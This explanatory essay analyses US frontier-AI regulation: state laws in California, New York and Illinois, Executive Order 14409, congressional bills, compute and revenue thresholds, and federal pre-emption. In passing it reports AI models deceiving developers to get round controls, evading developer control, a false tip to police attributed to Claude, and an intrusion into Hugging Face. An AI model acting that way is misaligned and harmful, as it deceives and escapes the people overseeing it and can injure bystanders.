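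British opinion looked similar in January 2025, when YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults for ControlAI. *Time* reported that 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. A campaign group paid for this poll too, and respondents could have interpreted the phrase in many ways. Some may have thought it covered systems like ChatGPT, which can already answer difficult exam questions. Those respondents would be supporting a much broader ban than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence.

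According to Giella, a 2026 Politico poll found that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The question was about danger, and people who see a danger may still prefer safety tests to a ban or think that a ban would only help China.

Sanders also cites opposition to data centres. Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed building one in their area, and in November voters passed 46 of 47 measures to restrict them. Sanders called the votes "an unmistakable message". They show that many voters don't want AI companies building near them, but someone can vote against a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills without having any opinion about superintelligence.

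We can't tell from these results, as reported, how people would answer if they were given the statement's definition and then asked about a ban. The headline questions also leave out what enforcement would involve. Support would probably fall if pollsters mentioned that a ban could mean decades without better general-purpose AI, or Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

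## How laws decide which AI systems to oversee

Bills to ban superintelligence have to define it, which is hard. State laws about dangerous AI instead cover companies based mainly on their revenue and the computing power they used to train a model, measured in operations, both of which a regulator can check.

But computing power and revenue are only rough guides to danger, so the developers of two equally capable models can have completely different duties. A test of ability or a definition of superintelligence would treat the two models alike, but US law does not yet use either to decide which developers have binding duties.

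### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

The law applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips would need about 12 days to perform that many operations, while the 16 H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored would need about 200 years. Developers plan their computing power before training begins, so they know in advance whether the law will apply.

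Every such "frontier developer" must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about serious incidents. A "large frontier developer", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, has further duties. The main ones are to publish a safety framework, update it every year, send the state assessments of catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers (ZwillGen, 2025). Fines can reach $1 million (BillTrack50, 2025).

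New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to match California's law more closely. The original version identified large developers by computing power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register with a new state office, pay a share of its costs and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that registration has opened. The Act's clause on fines mentions only large developers, although smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents.

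Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028. The companies that signed the White House Accord have voluntarily promised to hire auditors a year earlier.

The revenue test exempts universities and start-ups from the heaviest paperwork. New York's version also counts the revenue of affiliates, so a giant company cannot avoid that paperwork by working through a small subsidiary. But revenue does not measure what a laboratory can build. A company with billions of dollars from investors and nothing on sale would not count as large.

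### What counts as a catastrophe

California and New York define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
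- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The last item brings loss of control into state law without mentioning superintelligence. The damage threshold is also low by researchers' standards, at a thousandth of the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth premise. But the harm must come from a single incident, so the definition leaves out a gradual loss of human influence. New York also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which might include some ways a government could use AI to entrench itself.

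The duty to report incidents is much narrower than the duty to assess risks. In New York, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

These conditions would probably have excluded much of what went wrong in 2026. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police injured nobody. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face was far more serious, but the 72-hour deadline might not have applied to it either, unless investigators found that the models had deceived the company in this way. The 72 hours also start only when a developer has enough facts to believe an incident has happened, so a company that takes two months to notice one has not missed the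 deadline.

### Executive Order 14409 and its secret test

Executive Order 14409, the main federal text on frontier models, covers models based on their abilities. Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. As printed in the Federal Register, the order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good models are at cyberattack and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

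Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether its model qualifies, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order says this part does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

This trigger measures danger more directly than a count of operations does, because it depends on how well a model can hack, whatever its size. However, it covers only one kind of danger, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

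Keeping the test secret is reasonable, because publishing it would tell developers what to train for. But secrecy also means outsiders may not know which models qualify or whether their developers offered them for testing. Since the scheme is voluntary, a company can legally release a covered model without giving the government any access.

The state laws also use tests of ability, but only for developers they already cover on the basis of computing power and revenue. A large developer's framework must describe the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. New York can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but the law doesn't set a minimum standard for those thresholds. A company with lax thresholds may therefore find it easier to comply.

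### Three bills in Congress

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It uses the 10²⁶ threshold but exempts developers with revenue of $50 million or less. Within a year of enactment, developers with revenue of more than $500 million would need an audit every six months from a government-licensed organisation.

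The auditors would judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, whereas under the accord they check only that controls operate "as intended". Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This principle is sensible but difficult to apply, because a developer could justify a risk that most people would refuse by promising to cure major diseases. Auditors would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, though the government could revoke their licences.

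The House draft bill met resistance from several sides. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill based on the draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It counts AI spending as well as revenue, both over the previous three years:

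- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. It must publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows it.
- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. A licensed organisation must also assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

The spending test helps to identify ambitious developers, but a company has to meet both tests to count as large, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would not qualify.

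Officials could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but lowering them would take a new law. Raising them makes sense if cheaper computing puts harmless models above them. But better training methods let developers build a dangerous model with less computation, so it could fall below the computing threshold.

According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei has since called for a similar power to block dangerous models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation responded to the bill with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

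The third bill does mention superintelligence. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on the day Newsom signed SB 53. The act would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require the developer of any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part, whatever the developer's revenue. The department could demand the system's code, training data and weights.

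A developer that refused to take part in the programme could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. One that took part could release the system even if it did badly, because the bill doesn't set a pass mark. The bill restricts only release outside the company, so a developer could keep using a dangerous model for its own research.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nevertheless calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. This is plausible because the department would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight within 360 days.

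None of these proposals has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists the Senate bill as still in committee. If the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, both bills will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

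### Two equally capable models

Suppose that a company trains Model A with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the threshold. A year later another company trains Model B, which has the same abilities. On the estimate of progress in training methods that Scher and colleagues cited, Model B needs only a third as much computation:

2 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3 ≈ 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is below the threshold. Each company earns $600 million a year, has spent $2 billion on AI over three years, does business in all three states and has trained no other frontier model. The table is based on the assumptions that Congress has passed the bills and that Illinois uses the same thresholds as the other states.

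| Text | Duties for Model A's developer | Duties for Model B's developer |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Publish a safety framework and model reports, send risk assessments to the state, report incidents within 15 days | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, but register with the state and report incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | An independent audit every year from 2028 | None |
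| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | None, but may offer early access if the model qualifies | None, but may offer early access if the model qualifies |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Publish a framework and model reports, report incidents within 15 days, hire a licensed auditor every six months | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Publish a framework and hire an auditor every year | None |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Take part in federal testing before release | None |

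The executive order is the only text in the table that treats the two models alike, and it requires nothing of either company.

Model B's developer need not be trying to avoid the law, but a company that wanted to avoid it could use other methods. New York's law counts the computing power used for a model's original training and later changes such as reinforcement learning. It doesn't mention the computing power used to train a bigger model whose answers the company used as training data. It also doesn't count the computing power a finished model uses to reason longer about a question.

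The state laws and the House bills cover only models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, so a specialised model, such as a powerful tool for designing viruses, could fall outside them however much computation it took to train. The Senate bill has no such condition and would cover such a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

Model A's developer would have fewer duties if it earned less. If its revenue were $400 million, California and New York would still require a report on each new model, but not a safety framework. If its revenue were $40 million, the House draft would not cover it. Its duties under the Senate bill would be the same at any revenue.

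The penalties differ just as much. New York's maximum fine for a first violation equals about 15 hours of Model A's revenue. The Senate bill's minimum fine would cost the company $365 million over a year, or about 60% of its revenue, so the company could hardly ignore the bill.

A lower compute threshold would cover Model B. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, so Model B's developer would have extra duties if it sold the model in Europe. But at the same rate of progress, training an equally capable model would take fewer operations than that less than two years after Model B. Repeatedly lowering the threshold would also cover more and more harmless models.

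### Can Washington override the states?

A valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. An executive order can't normally do this by itself. Trump's order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, therefore puts pressure on the states by other means. The text in the Federal Register (2025) includes these instructions:

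- The attorney general must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary must list "onerous" state laws, and states that have them lose access to some federal broadband money.
- Other agencies must consider withholding discretionary grants from states that enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard that would pre-empt state ones.
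- White House advisers must draft a law to pre-empt state rules that conflict with the administration's policy.

The order argues that 50 different sets of rules are a burden, particularly for start-ups. This complaint is fair for some AI laws but weak for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which impose their heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The order singles out a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination and doesn't name SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

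The order also hasn't stopped states from enacting laws on frontier models. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois followed in July. But the proposed pre-emption could still override these laws, because the order exempts subjects such as child safety but not frontier models.

The House draft would go further than the order by barring states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still enforce general laws and rules that apply after a model is deployed. California could therefore probably still require a report when a company releases a model, but perhaps not an assessment of the risks from using the model internally. A safety framework covers both stages, so a court would have to decide how much of that duty remained. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of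 state laws* (2026) notes that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the idea.

The draft could also leave a gap between the end of some state duties and the start of the federal ones that replace them. Pre-emption would apparently begin at once, but companies would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire their first auditor.

Supporters can answer that the trade would be worthwhile because the draft requires independent audits twice a year, while neither California nor New York requires them. State attorneys general could also choose to help enforce the federal rules. But those rules and pre-emption would both expire after three years, leaving time for about five rounds of audits.

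### If federal law says "SI" and everyone else says "AI"

If Congress wrote the new name into federal law and kept the old definition, companies' duties would stay the same. New York's law has its own definition of an AI model, as do the EU and the international standards bodies.

The new name would still cause some drafting problems. The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of artificial intelligence from section 9401 of title 15, which the renaming order also relies on. If Congress renamed the term there without updating the bill, the bill would refer to a definition that no longer existed under that name. A judge would probably work out what Congress meant, but a company facing a large fine would have a reason to dispute it. The House draft would instead keep "artificial intelligence" in section 9401 and add "AI" as a second legal term.

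New York's law already lets the state accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal rules are at least as strict. A federal form about "SI incidents" could therefore satisfy a state law about AI, despite the different terms.

A narrower definition of superintelligence would cause more trouble. Suppose Congress limited the term to systems that outperform human experts, then barred states from regulating the development of superintelligence. California's SB 53 might cover a model that falls short of the federal definition, so the state's rules would still apply to it. Its developer would then have a reason to claim that the model was superintelligent in order to escape state law, though heavier federal duties would give it a reason to deny this.

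### Should a statute define superintelligence?

The Senate bill shows what such a definition might look like. An artificial superintelligence must have all three of these characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

1. It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
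3. It can potentially modify its own functions in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control.

This definition is stricter than the Sanders–Casar definition, under which broad human-level ability is enough, but looser than Bostrom's. Current frontier models arguably have the first characteristic, because they can complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. Their uneven abilities make the second doubtful. Whether they have the third depends on how one interprets "potentially" and "plausibly", so two honest experts could examine the same model and disagree.

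This vagueness does little harm in the Senate bill, because a developer's duties depend on computing power. The definition determines what the Department of Energy would study. The department would help Congress judge whether AI systems could become superintelligent, and would prepare options for preventing or managing that, including nationalisation.

The best argument for putting the word "superintelligence" in a statute is that a law that only counts training operations gives no agency the job of preparing for it. A government that starts to plan only when a superintelligence appears may be too late. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, welcomes the bill largely because it would help the government understand a fast-changing field. A definition based on ability also doesn't go out of date when training becomes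 cheaper.

The case against the definition is much stronger when it triggers a ban or a prison sentence. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and the meaning of "most domains" is open to dispute. The developer would hold most of the evidence and would have a strong incentive to say that its system did not meet the definition. A duty that applies only once a system is superintelligent might also take effect after people have lost control of the system.

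For these reasons, the Senate bill's approach is better than either leaving superintelligence out or making everything depend on it. Its weakness is that no part of the testing programme would cover Model B. Congress could fix this by also covering any model that does well enough on tests of dangerous abilities, however little computation it took. Regulators would then have to find the small models worth testing, and none of these American laws requires a developer that stays below the threshold to tell regulators what it has built.
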